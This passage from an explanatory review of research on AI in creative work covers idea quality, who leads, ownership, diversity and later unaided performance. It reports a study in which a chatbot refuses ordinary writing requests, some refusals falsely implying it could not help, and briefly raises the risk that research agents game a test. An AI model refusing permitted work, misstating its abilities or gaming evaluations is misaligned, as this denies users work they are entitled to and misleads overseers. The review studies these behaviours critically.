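1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Ten ideas from the expert give a 65% chance of success, and 1,000 from the model give more than 99%. Each of the model's ideas is far less likely to work, but the failures do almost no harm because the test discards them. If the model often repeats the same few failed ideas, its ideas aren't independent and its chance of success may be much lower.

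A test only helps if one of the ideas is good enough to pass it. Two AI research projects with measurable results had opposite outcomes. In one, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce failures such as deception in language models. The best method they found beat ideas from experienced researchers. It also held up in a separate audit and on a model 4.5 times larger, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely found a way to score well on the original test.

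The other project, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tested whether models could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The models' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Measuring the results made the shortfall obvious but didn't supply the missing idea. The project compared the models' attempts with a single technique that had already succeeded, which is a harder standard than an experienced researcher's average idea.

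Models can also check ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. The agents checked studies reliably when they ran the code behind them, but they produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the agents still needed human guidance. A research group could therefore use a model to test its members' ideas even if the model's own ideas aren't useful to the group.

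Most creative ideas are harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a poem. A charity can show two slogans to 1,000 people each and count the donations to see which raises more money that week. The count won't show whether a slogan embarrasses volunteers or puts off donors the next year. The more slogans the charity tests, the more likely the winner is to do well only on the count, so someone should still read it before it goes on a poster.

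### Who gains from a model's help

A third source of ideas is a person working with a model, and the quality of those ideas depends on the person. *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 250 employees of a Chinese technology consulting firm in August 2023. A randomly chosen half got access to ChatGPT for about a week. Supervisors who didn't know about the experiment then rated each employee's creativity, and two outside raters scored the employees' suggestions for protecting privacy at work.

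| Rating from 1 to 5 | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity, rated by supervisor | 3.05 | 4.14 |
| Novelty of suggestion | 2.78 | 3.11 |
| Usefulness of suggestion | 2.87 | 3.15 |

The supervisors saw a much bigger improvement than the outside raters did. The supervisors may have been judging the whole week's work, including how much of it got done, while the outside raters saw one short answer. Some employees may also have asked ChatGPT for the privacy suggestions, in which case those scores partly measure ChatGPT's ideas.

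Sun and colleagues were particularly interested in metacognitive strategies, that is, planning one's work, checking whether the approach is working and changing it if not. Employees who said they often did this also reported that ChatGPT gave them more useful information and more freedom to switch tasks or take a break. Those who rarely did it reported no clear benefit of this kind. Sun and colleagues conclude that, when introducing a language model, companies should train employees in these habits.

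The evidence for that advice is weaker than it looks. The extra information and freedom accounted for only about a sixth of the rise in supervisors' ratings. Sun and colleagues also measured the employees' habits at the end of the week, after half of them had been using ChatGPT. Training might still help, but the employees received none in the experiment.

Atzori and colleagues studied how people use a model without instructions on how to use it. At Ca' Foscari University of Venice, 360 people, mostly economics students, each wrote about 150 words on what they would create if they could make something just by thinking. A random 212 of them could consult ChatGPT as they wrote. Four independent raters scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10.

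Access to ChatGPT raised the average score by 0.3 to 0.4 points, depending on the calculation. People who used it scored about 0.4 points higher than people without access, while those who had access but never used it scored about the same as people without access. Atzori and colleagues conclude that the gain comes entirely from active use. They are probably right, because access to a chatbot is unlikely to improve a text if the student doesn't use it. But the students chose whether to use it, so the users may have differed from the others in other ways.

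The same caution applies to the finding that scores rose with the number of requests up to about eight and then fell. People made only about three requests on average, so few probably went far beyond eight, and those who did may have been stuck. The result is therefore a poor reason to stop at eight requests, but it does show that the most successful users did more than ask once and paste the answer.

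Students with more books at home used ChatGPT less, and those who had used AI more in the past year used ChatGPT more. Among students without access, scores were related to a test of creative ability in which people name words as different from each other as possible. Among those with access, there was no clear relationship. Atzori and colleagues take this as a sign that AI may partly make up for differences in creative ability, but the estimate for students with access is so imprecise that the relationship could be just as strong among them.

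People can also misjudge what the model offers. In *CreAItive Collaboration?* (2025), participants undervalued the AI's ideas in an alternate-uses test, the kind of task that Akbulut and colleagues set with a paperclip. People who do this will tend to pass over good suggestions, which is under-reliance even though the task has no answer key.

The experiments at the consulting firm and the Venice laboratory didn't compare participants' texts with texts written by ChatGPT alone. They show that people can do better with a model than without one, but not that people with a model do better than the model alone. Current creativity benchmarks can't fill this gap either. Singla, Ravichander and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-AI Co-Creativity* that these benchmarks measure models working alone, and that it is unclear whether a model that improves on them also becomes a better partner. A company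 choosing a model for its designers should therefore try it with the designers.

### Four questions to ask in order

**Can the idea be checked?** If a test is quick and covers what matters, it makes little difference who supplies the idea. A programmer who wants a faster way to sort records can ask a model for 50 methods, add her own and time them all. When a test takes months or covers only part of the aim, people have to rely more on judgement, and the next question becomes important.

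**How many ideas are needed, and who will choose?** If a single idea only has to be good enough, such as a title for tomorrow's staff newsletter, the best source is the one whose ideas are better on average, which will often be a model. If the goal is one outstanding idea, it helps to collect many from a source whose ideas vary widely in quality, but this adds little unless a good judge has time to read them. If nobody knows which source is better on average or varies more, blind ratings of ten ideas from each can give a rough answer.

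**Who knows the context?** The problems that Luan and colleagues set needed no private knowledge, since anyone can suggest how to save water. A charity's staff may know that last year's slogan offended a major donor, or that volunteers refuse to wear yellow. They can tell the model such things, but only those they remember to mention. When most of what matters is hard to write down, the person should supply the idea or at least choose it. (Whether she should also start the work or lead it is a separate matter.)

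**Does the origin matter?** Sometimes the value of an idea depends on who had it. A school essay is supposed to show what the pupil thinks, and a writing competition may exclude AI-written entries. Singla and colleagues count authorship and copyright among the serious problems of using AI in creative work, so a company that wants to own its logo should check the law before asking a model for one. This question comes last because origin doesn't matter for most everyday ideas, but when it does, it overrides the other three questions. For example, a woman who wants to say something of her own at her father's funeral should write the speech herself, even if the guests would have rated a model's more highly.

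## Dividing the work: who starts, who leads and how much the model adds

A woman who decides to write her own speech for her father's funeral can still use a model. It could generate questions about what he was like at breakfast, suggest three ways to begin or turn her notes into a finished speech. Work is human-led when the person develops the idea with questions or suggestions from the model, and model-led when the model writes or rewrites the idea and the person reviews it. Who starts is a separate choice, since she could write the first line and let the model take over, or ask it for a first line and write the rest herself. She also has to decide how much to use the model.

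### Who leads

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people in the United Kingdom to think of a new use for a car feature, such as the cameras or speakers. One randomly chosen group worked alone, and another could chat freely with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. People in three other groups first wrote down their own idea, and the model then responded in one of three ways.

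In the rewriting group, the person typed an idea of at most ten words, and the model wrote a fuller and more original version that the person could edit. In the suggestion group, the model offered three alternative ideas and then three ways to develop the idea, but the person did the writing. In the question group, the model supplied facts about car parts and analogies from other fields, then asked questions to help the person develop the idea they had picked.

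Four raters with experience in a carmaker's innovation department scored each idea for originality and usefulness, which together made up idea quality. The researchers measured idea diversity as the distance between each idea's embedding and the average embedding of the other ideas in its group. Participants rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 7 and their mental effort from 0 to 100.

| Group | Idea quality | Idea diversity | Perceived ownership | Effort |
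|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Model rewrites | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Model suggests | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Model asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

Compared with working alone, rewriting raised quality by 0.55 standard deviations and questions raised it by 0.36. Suggestions and free chat made no clear difference. The rewriting group scored 0.15 points higher than the question group, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The question group's ideas were much more diverse than the rewritten ones (by 0.76 standard deviations), and its members felt more ownership (by 0.57).

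Maier and colleagues conclude that questions preserve ownership. Questions did preserve it better than the other ways of using the model, but people who worked alone felt the most ownership. The high diversity in the free-chat group is also less impressive than it looks, because some people in it apparently ignored the limits of the task.

In a random sample of 20 conversations from each group that used the model, 90% of the people in the rewriting group accepted the new version without developing it further. This need not be over-reliance, because the rewritten ideas were better on average than those of people who worked alone, and someone who only wanted a good score had reason to accept them. People in the question group did more of the thinking. One started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls and, after reading in the model's reply that such cameras work in the dark, developed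 it into a personal security system.

The experiment can't show that the questions made the difference, because the same group also received facts and analogies. The ten-word limit is also a problem because it applied only to the rewriting group, and someone who has typed ten words has less to feel attached to than someone who has written a paragraph.

A second experiment, with 640 people, removed that difference by limiting everyone's first idea to 15 words. Participants invented a product for British university students that would cost less than £40, and 320 students rated the ideas. The researchers also added a group in which the model led over several steps and the person chose among its proposals.

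| Group | Quality compared with no model, in standard deviations | Students' intention to buy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 2.34 |
| Free chat | −0.08 | 2.30 |
| Model rewrites once | +0.50 | 2.24 |
| Model leads over several steps | +0.39 | 2.50 |
| Model suggests | +0.04 | 2.20 |
| Model asks questions | +0.49 | 2.51 |

Rewriting and questions again raised quality, this time by the same amount, and questions again left people with more ownership than rewriting did. Suggestions produced more diverse ideas than questions, the reverse of the first experiment. When the model led over several steps, the ideas were about as diverse as in the question group, but people's sense of ownership was 1.33 standard deviations lower. It was also lower than after a single rewrite, even though people had made more choices.

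The last column shows that a product can be rated higher in quality without people being more inclined to buy it. Students rated the once-rewritten products as more original and useful than those of people who worked alone, but were no keener to buy them. Maier and colleagues write that the higher quality carried over into intention to buy, which fits the results for the question group but not for the once-rewritten products.

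### What a feeling of ownership measures

Maier and colleagues care about ownership partly because people need motivation to put an idea into practice. A designer who thinks of a product as the model's idea may not defend it when the budget is cut. Neither experiment tested this, because participants didn't have to carry out their ideas.

The measure also partly reflects who did the work. One of its statements is that the person contributed substantially to the content, so people who wrote more should agree more. Surprisingly, the rewriting group averaged 5 out of 7, above the neutral point, even though its members typed at most ten words before the model took over. A feeling of ownership is therefore poor evidence of who produced an idea, and a school or publisher that wants to know should look at the record of the work.

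Feeling ownership of a work also differs from feeling in control of it. In *The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art*, people who made pictures alone felt the most ownership, but those who worked with an AI felt the most able to influence the result and rated their own pictures as the most creative. Other people may not agree with those ratings.

### Who starts

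In Maier and colleagues' three guided groups, the person always had the first idea. In two earlier experiments, *Establishing the importance of co-creation and self-efficacy in creative collaboration* (McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys, 2024) tested what happens when the AI goes first. Some people wrote an eight-line poem alone, while others received a finished one from an AI and could edit it, choose alternative lines or delete it and start again. Ten published poets then rated the poems from 1 to 40 without knowing how people had written them.

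Poems by people working alone averaged 18.2, AI drafts edited by people 12.6 and the AI's own poems 9.5. The AI was a specialised poetry generator, much weaker than the chatbots of the time, so these scores are limited evidence about current models. But the editors clearly over-relied on it. They could have deleted the draft and started from scratch, like the people who wrote alone. They kept enough of a poor poem to score almost six points lower.

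The second experiment added a group that took turns with the AI. The person chose the theme and wrote the first line, then the AI and the person alternated lines. These poems averaged 14.7, compared with 12.5 for edited poems and 15.7 for poems that people wrote alone. McGuire and colleagues conclude that people must be co-creators instead of editors to benefit from AI. Taking turns removed most of the harm, and the remaining gap could be due to chance, but the poems were still no better on average than those people wrote alone.

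McGuire and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to creative self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do creative work well. Editors rated theirs about one point lower on a seven-point scale than the other two groups did. However, people gave these ratings about a poem they had already written, so a disappointing poem may have lowered their confidence, rather than low confidence leading to a worse poem. The co-creators also differed from the editors in three ways, since they chose the theme, began the poem and worked line by line.

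*Timing Matters* (2025) better isolates the effect of order. Participants developed supporting ideas for a piece of writing and used a language model either before or after thinking of ideas on their own. Those who used it first had ideas more similar to the model's. They also felt less autonomy and ownership, gave themselves less credit and had less confidence in their creative ability. People who began alone came up with slightly more ideas, though the difference could be due to chance. As with Welzel and Vincent's scores, greater similarity doesn't by itself show that the writing was worse.

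Starting alone doesn't guarantee a better result either. *Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students* reports a trial in which 112 students wrote stories in two stages. Stories were less creative than those written without AI, whether the AI went first or second. Working in parallel with the AI brought no improvement, though with an average of 28 students per group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that changing the order is enough.

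### Which stage of the work

A designer can also use AI for only some stages of a project. In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, Hou, Wang and colleagues divided design work into ideation, where people look for ideas and sketch them, and implementation, where they turn one idea into a finished design. They randomly gave people an AI image generator for the first stage, the second, both or neither.

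In a laboratory experiment, 192 students made a poster to promote a rural county in China. AI improved the first concepts of both design students and students from other subjects. During implementation, it helped the other students but brought no clear gain for design students, who took 57% longer than design students working without it.

The second experiment used a newer generator, Midjourney V6.1. In it, 120 professional designers made an advertisement for a farm product from a low-income area, and three other professionals rated novelty from 1 to 7 after each stage. The table compares each group with designers who had no AI. Its last column is the sum of the two effects that Hou, Wang and colleagues report.

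| Stage with AI | Novelty of first concept | Further change during implementation | Novelty of finished design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation only | +2.7 | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| Implementation only | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Both | +2.6 | −1.0 | +1.6 |

Using AI at the ideation stage gave the largest benefit, and adding it at the second stage brought no further benefit. The 2.7-point lead probably overstates how much better the ideas were, because an image generator produces a polished picture while a designer working by hand may have only a sketch. Once designers without AI had time to finish their work, they closed the gap by 1.1 points, which left those with AI 1.6 points ahead.

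Professionals who had AI only for implementation took about 15 minutes longer than those with none. Hou, Wang and colleagues attribute this to "expertise fixation", experts' tendency to stick to methods that have worked before. They note that these designers made more revisions (16 compared with 13) and felt that the task departed from their routine. But experts may also revise more because they see flaws that novices would miss, in which case the extra time is quality control. The experiment also doesn't prove that AI was useless at this stage. The gain of 0.6 points was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of more than a point.

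Maier and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. They want people to explore ideas themselves at the start, because that is when a model that leads is most likely to make ideas alike and weaken people's sense of ownership. The two groups valued different things. Hou, Wang and colleagues rated each design by itself and didn't measure how much the designs resembled one another. A freelance illustrator who needs one striking poster can follow the advice of Hou, Wang and colleagues, while an agency that wants 20 different posters has more reason to follow Maier and colleagues.

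### How much to use the model

Huang (2025) reports in *Unlocking Creativity with Artificial Intelligence* that moderate use of AI produces more creative work than either low or high use. In two experiments, 139 business professionals and 319 working adults had 15 minutes to help a student make as much money as possible in three hours, starting with $10. They listed ideas and described the best one in an email. The instructions, which appear in the paper's supplement, told one group to send ChatGPT at most one request, another four to six, and a third at least nine.

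| | At most 1 request | 4 to 6 requests | At least 9 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity, professionals (1 to 7) | 3.49 | 4.02 | 3.39 |
| Business value, professionals | 4.60 | 5.67 | 4.69 |
| Creativity, working adults (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.09 | 2.68 |
| Idea felt jointly owned with ChatGPT, professionals (1 to 7) | 3.76 | 4.56 | 3.86 |

The middle group did best in both experiments, by around 0.4 standard deviations. Its members' lists also drew on a wider range of knowledge, which is how Huang explains the result. Because Huang assigned the number of requests at random, these experiments are stronger evidence than the Venice study, where students chose how often to consult ChatGPT.

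But the experiments set quotas rather than letting people decide when to stop. Someone who must send nine requests in 15 minutes has less than 100 seconds to write each one and read the answer, because they also have to write the email. The high group may have done worse because it had too little time to think, and nine requests might have been fine with an hour. In the low group, a person whose only request produced a useless answer couldn't try again.

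The study also had no group without AI, so the results can't show whether one request is better than none. Counting requests is also a poor way to measure how much the AI helped. "Give me 50 ideas and develop the best" counts once, while nine small corrections to a person's own plan count nine times, even though the person did most of the work on that plan. The finding is good evidence against both a one-question limit and compulsory heavy use in a short task, but it doesn't show that four to six requests is the right number for anything else.

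Huang also surveyed 188 people in creative industries and asked their supervisors to rate them a week later. The ratings again followed a curve, but it gives most workers little reason to use AI less. The rating for original and practical work peaks where AI use is about 4.8 on a seven-point scale, and the average worker's use was 2.8. On this curve, the heaviest users score about as high as average users and higher than people who hardly used AI. Because Huang did not assign workers a level of AI use, the curve may also reflect differences between jobs.

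### Whether practice helps

Practice alone may not make people more creative when they work with a model. *Augmented Learning for Joint Creativity in Human-GenAI Co-Creation* (Luan, Kim and Zhou, 2025) tested the effect of repeated practice in three studies. In the first, about 80 people worked with AI on ten social and environmental problems, such as how to reduce food waste at large events. Their creativity scores started at about 22 points and changed by 0.01 points per round. In the second, 166 people played members of a steel company's personnel team and used ChatGPT to deal with long coffee breaks, a pay dispute and theft by employees. Their scores didn't improve either.

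The pairs' creativity scores showed no clear change over the full set of rounds in either study. Scores fell significantly only when the researchers looked at the first three rounds of the first study alone. The full results therefore don't support the claim, in a summary by the University of Cambridge, that the pairs became less creative over time.

People did change how they worked. As the rounds went on, they asked for new ideas more often and spent less effort on exchanging feedback on an idea and refining it, which Luan, Kim and Zhou call idea co-development. One participant in the second study began by asking ChatGPT to expand on its proposal to reward employees who kept to their break times, and then asked whether it preferred this to tracking employees' time. By the third problem, the same person asked only for recommendations.

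Ideas tended to be more creative in rounds with more co-development. Refinement may improve ideas, or people may refine only the ideas that are already promising. To help distinguish these explanations, the third study gave one group written advice after its first problem to choose some of the ideas and work on them over several exchanges, for example by combining two, looking at one from a different angle, cutting it down or adding a cost limit. According to the University of Cambridge, this advice clearly improved creativity across repeated tasks.

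In an exploratory analysis of the second study, more refinement went with more creative results but more feedback by itself did not, which suggests that refinement is the part of the advice that matters. Telling the model that an idea is practical may achieve little unless somebody then changes the idea. This also helps explain why counting requests is misleading, since someone who asks for nine new ideas and someone who improves one idea nine times would both belong to Huang's high group.

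### Choices for people who design creative tools

**Asking before suggesting.** In an article for Rice University about Luan, Kim and Zhou's research, Pett advises companies to build tools that ask questions and prompt people to elaborate. Maier and colleagues' results support this, although answering questions takes more effort than accepting a rewrite. Five opening questions will annoy someone who only wants a synonym, so a tool should ask when the request is broad, such as "write a story about my grandmother", and answer directly when it is narrow.

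**Delaying suggestions.** A tool can ask writers to save a few ideas of their own before it shows them any of the model's. This records what they thought of alone, and *Timing Matters* suggests that they will feel more ownership of the result. The delay is hardest on writers who have no ideas yet. A button to skip it would help them, although people in a hurry will press it too.

**Offering several suggestions.** A writer who sees three endings is less likely to treat any one of them as the default, but someone still has to judge them. Suggestions did not clearly improve quality in either of Maier and colleagues' experiments. The researchers think that participants may have lacked the knowledge to judge the suggestions, and that fully worked examples left little room for participants' own ideas. If they are right, three hints, such as "tell it from the neighbour's side", would work better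 than three finished paragraphs, though nobody has yet tested this directly.

The most drastic option is for the model to refuse to help. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) showed 22 creative writers how a chatbot would turn down ordinary requests from their own projects, such as continuing a story or commenting on a draft. The refusals gave reasons and suggested other activities, in tones that ranged from romantic to insulting.

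Some writers found refusals useful. One had been ready to make small changes to whatever the AI produced, but after a refusal decided to look for real experiences to draw on first. Others said they might give up if a model refused at the start, when their thoughts were least clear. Some said a refusal would only get in the way when they already knew what they wanted. Most writers were more willing to accept refusals of creative requests than of technical ones, such as correcting grammar.

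The study recorded reactions to refusals but didn't measure whether anyone wrote better afterwards. A writer can also open another chatbot, so a refusal may delay her by only a minute. Some of the refusals were also dishonest, because they gave the impression that an AI couldn't do what the writer wanted, although the same writers had just watched a standard version of the chatbot respond to the same requests. A better design would let the writer decide in advance what the model should refuse, for instance "don't write any dialogue for me this month", and have the model remind her of that rule.

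### When the model should lead

Much of the case for human-led work depends on diversity and ownership, and sometimes neither matters. Suppose a café owner needs a description of a new sandwich by noon. She needs only one, so there is no pool of ideas to make less diverse, and she doesn't mind whether it feels like hers. In Maier and colleagues' first experiment, rewriting gave the highest average quality for the least effort. In the second, it matched questions on quality. She should let the model write the description, then check that it lists the right allergens.

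The argument holds only if the model's draft is better than what she would have written. If it is worse, she can end up with worse work, as McGuire and colleagues' editors did, because people tend to keep a draft even when they are free to throw it away. A novelist with a distinctive style may face this problem even with a current model, and should compare a few of its drafts with her own before she lets it lead.

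A good rating also doesn't guarantee sales, as the once-rewritten student products showed. If the café owner cares about sales, she could try the model's description one week and, the next week, one she wrote after answering its questions. But a change in the weather might affect sales more than the wording.

Model-led work also loses much of its advantage when someone can choose from many ideas. If a perfect judge picked the best of ten ideas from each group in the first experiment, the expected quality would be 4.25 for rewriting and 4.16 for questions, using the formula from the slogan example. These figures may overstate rewriting's lead, because the rewritten ideas were more alike.

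Finally, some work continues after the text is finished. A manager who presents a model's plan to her board will have to answer questions about it, change it when a supplier drops out and persuade her staff to carry it out. If she only skimmed the plan before approving it, she will have to think it through later, with less time. For work like this, the extra effort of answering a model's questions at the start may be worthwhile, even if the first version of the plan is no better.

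## Checking the effects on variety and on later unaided work

A story written with AI can be better than anything its author would have written alone and still have drawbacks that nobody can see by reading it. It may resemble what everyone else wrote with the same model, and its author may find the next story harder to write without help. Researchers have to compare many people's work to detect growing similarity, and test people after taking the AI away to detect a loss of ability.

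### Better stories that resemble each other

Suppose ten people each write a story for a magazine. Working alone, each thinks of a different plot that readers would rate 6 out of 10. A model suggests plots that readers would rate 7, but it only ever suggests the same three, at random. If one writer uses the model, her story improves and the magazine still has ten different plots. If five use it, the magazine will probably have seven or eight, and if all ten use it, about three. As long as readers rate each story by itself, every writer gains a point by using the model, whatever the others do. But someone who reads the whole magazine may prefer the ten different plots.

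An early experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), found a milder version of this. In it, 293 people in the United Kingdom wrote eight-sentence adventure stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one short story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI ideas. The table compares the two AI groups with the people who worked alone.

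| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suitable for the audience, could become a book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The increase in similarity is modest. AI ideas raised the average story's similarity score by about a tenth of the range among people who worked alone, which was about 8 points. The gains in quality went mainly to people who did poorly on a test of creative ability. When they could get up to five AI ideas, their stories scored about 11% higher on both novelty and usefulness, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

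Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them and the group ends up worse off. Their study may even understate the problem, because each rater read only six stories, two from each of three settings, and could hardly notice a plot twist that recurred across a hundred. If such stories became common in bookshops, readers might stop finding them novel.

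In other ways, the experiment may exaggerate the loss of variety. The software sent GPT-4 the same one-sentence request every time, and writers couldn't add to it or reply to the answer. They also had no reward for standing out.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) lists several similar findings, but not all of them are about people who work with AI. In three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. These studies compared people and a model working separately, so they suggest what would happen if people accepted everything the model wrote. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski's experiment is more relevant because it compared people who brainstormed with and without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users' ideas were more alike.

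### Rewarding originality

Jo and Raghavan tested what happens when people can converse freely with a model and have a reason to be different. They registered their main analyses in advance for both trials, one with 200 short stories and one with 400 camera pitches. Half the participants had a GPT-5 mini assistant, which they had to use at least once. Within each half, some people expected a bonus that only the most original entries would earn, and the rest expected one that anyone could earn by meeting a standard of technical quality.

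For each text, Jo and Raghavan calculated its average similarity to the other texts in its group. They used seven embedding models because no single one is an accepted standard. Twenty texts make 190 pairs but come from only 20 people, so anyone who repeats the calculation at work and treats the pairs as separate observations would make the result look far too certain. Jo and Raghavan avoided this by leaving out each participant in turn and checking how much the averages changed.

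The table shows on how many of the seven measures the texts written with AI were significantly more alike than those written without it.

| | Bonus for quality | Bonus for originality |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Product pitches | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Writing without AI was therefore more varied in 19 of the 28 comparisons. The seven measures all describe the same texts, so six significant results are not independent confirmations. A non-significant result also does not mean that writing with AI was just as varied as writing without it.

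People removed much of the similarity among the model's drafts before submitting their work. Most people with AI asked for at least one complete draft (91% for the stories and 83% for the pitches), and the first drafts closely resembled each other. Many stories, for example, opened with the narrator waking up somewhere. On one widely used measure, the final stories kept 32% of the drafts' extra similarity when the bonus was for quality and 20% when it was for originality. For the pitches, the figures were 68% and 19%. All four figures have a margin of error of around 20 points either way. People's revisions made the stories' wording about as varied as in unaided work, but the content and style remained more alike.

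The direct test of the bonus compares people who all had AI. In the pitch trial, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied texts on six of seven measures. In the story trial, most differences were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant. That trial had half as many participants, so it may have been too small to detect a real effect. Story writers also spent up to five minutes planning before they could use the AI, so they may already have had their own plots, leaving less for the bonus to change.

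Even in the pitch trial, it is unclear why the bonus worked. People rewarded for originality were competing for a limited number of prizes, while people rewarded for quality were not competing. The quality bonus also depended partly on reporting the camera's features accurately, which gave them a reason to mention the same battery life and zoom. This would make their pitches more alike even without AI. Among people without AI, the pitches of those rewarded for originality were more varied than the pitches of those rewarded for quality on three of the seven measures.

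Participants who wanted to be original still used the assistant but kept less of its text. In the pitch trial, the typical share of reused text was 67% with the originality bonus and 87% with the quality bonus. In the story trial, people with the originality bonus spent up to 50% more time writing requests, without a matching gain in variety. Jo and Raghavan conclude that most of the recovered variety probably came from people's own editing. Stories that kept little of the AI's text were about as varied as those written without AI, although their writers may simply have had distinctive ideas already. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to solve the problem, since people with more experience of it tended to keep more of its text.

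The originality bonus modestly lowered technical quality, as scored by a language model, GPT-6 Luna. A person who scored 40 of the stories gave 25 of them the same total as the model and differed by more than one point on only one. Some drop in quality was to be expected, because only people in the quality groups had seen the marking criteria. Among pitches with the same quality score, those written for the originality bonus were still more varied, so the extra variety did not come only from worse writing. For the stories, this held at only two of the scores. The criteria covered things like organisation and grammar, not whether anyone would enjoy the story or buy the camera, so the trials can't show whether the extra variety was worth the drop in quality.

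These results may not hold for other models. As *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) points out, trials like these are expensive, and each new system needs fresh data from people who use it. An advertising agency could run a small version by giving 40 people the same brief, letting a random half use the model and comparing how similar the adverts are within each half. It should repeat the test when it changes models. Client ratings of single adverts won't reveal a loss of variety, because each client sees only their own.

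### After a week with ChatGPT

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students for a month. All of them worked alone on day 1. On days 2 to 6, 31 students used ChatGPT with GPT-4 while the other 30 continued alone. Everyone worked alone on days 7 and 30. One of the daily tasks was to list unusual uses for an object, with a different object each day. A student's novelty score is the sum of the ratings for all their ideas, so it also rises with the number of ideas.

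| | Novelty, never used ChatGPT | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity of ideas, never used ChatGPT | Similarity of ideas, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, everyone alone | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Day 6, one group with ChatGPT | 14.8 | 39.8 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Day 7, everyone alone | 13.0 | 17.6 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, everyone alone | Unclear | Unclear | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Without ChatGPT, the students lost most of their advantage, but they did not fall below the students who had never used it. On day 7 they were still slightly ahead on novelty, though the difference could be due to chance. For day 30, one of the paper's tables shows almost equal novelty in the two groups, and another shows a significant lead for the former ChatGPT users. Neither result suggests harm, so the paper's warning that ChatGPT restricts people's creative ability in the long run goes beyond its evidence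 on the quality of ideas.

The similarity scores are more worrying, because the former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike three weeks after they stopped using it. But the day-30 result comes from a single task, listing uses for a sponge. Its reported high significance is probably overstated, because each student's ideas enter many comparisons.

### Ready-made ideas or guidance

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with 1,100 people that suggest hints do more harm to people's own abilities than finished answers, although one might expect the opposite.

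In the first, 460 people thought of unusual uses for three everyday objects, such as a shoe or a tyre. Some worked alone, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, and others saw seven strategies for finding ideas. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone worked alone on a new object. The ideas of people who had seen strategies were less original and more alike than those of people who had never had help. People who had seen GPT-4o's ideas did not differ significantly from those who had never had help.

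In the second experiment, 640 people worked on puzzles that each had one right answer, a word that goes with three others. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". Some people first practised with the AI's answers in view, some with lists of related words as guidance, and some without AI. When everyone later worked alone, the guidance group's accuracy was 10.6 percentage points lower than that of the group that had practised without AI, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because the analysis treats each person's two answers as coming from different people. As in the first experiment, people who had seen the AI's answers showed no clear difference from those who had practised without AI.

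The experiments don't show that answers are safer than guidance, because the difference between those two groups was not significant in either one. The guidance also took longer to read and may have tired people out. It was a fixed list of seven strategies, whereas a tutor can respond to what a student has just tried. Still, the experiments are a good reason to test a coaching tool by what people can do afterwards, instead of assuming that it teaches them something because it withholds the answer.

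The first experiment also showed a form of under-reliance. The AI's ideas scored about half a point higher for originality on a five-point scale than those of the people who saw them. Yet these people did no better than people working alone, even while the AI's ideas were on the screen. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who saw the AI's ideas may have misjudged them or preferred to come up with their own.

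### Giving up sooner

In October 2026, Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* reported that brief help from an AI can erode people's motivation. The research it covered, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), included three experiments with 1,222 people, two using fraction problems and one using reading questions. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and in the fraction experiments the researchers had already given it the solutions. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on right answers.

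| Last three problems, without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

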